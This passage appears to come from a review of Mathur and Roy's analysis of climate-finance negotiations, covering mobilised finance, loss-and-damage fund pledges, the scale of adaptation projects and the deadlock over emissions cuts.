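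They also objected that countries need only "mobilise" the money, not provide it themselves. For example, a government that gives $10 million for a sea wall has provided $10 million. If it puts the same sum into a solar farm and private investors add $40 million, it may be able to say it has mobilised $50 million. Because the solar farm earns money and the sea wall doesn't, a target of this kind favours projects that cut emissions over those that protect people. Mathur and Roy say climate finance in general also favours profitable projects, and loans over grants.

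The widest gap they report is in payments for damage that has already happened. Pledges to the fund for such losses had reached $759.4 million, which would cover less than half a day of the roughly $580 billion a year that developing countries expected to lose by 2030.

Rich countries wanted larger, long-term adaptation projects, and developing countries feared that this would make it harder to pay for small, urgent ones. The worry about scale in the AI essay is similar.

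Mathur and Roy are less persuasive on cutting emissions. They blame the deadlock mainly on developed countries, which wanted to link the talks to national climate plans, but they also report that developing countries got references to phasing out coal and fossil fuel subsidies removed. There is a fair argument that countries that grew rich on coal should move first and pay more, but Mathur and Roy don't weigh the extra heat and flooding that slower cuts mean for people such as those on the riverbed in Agra.
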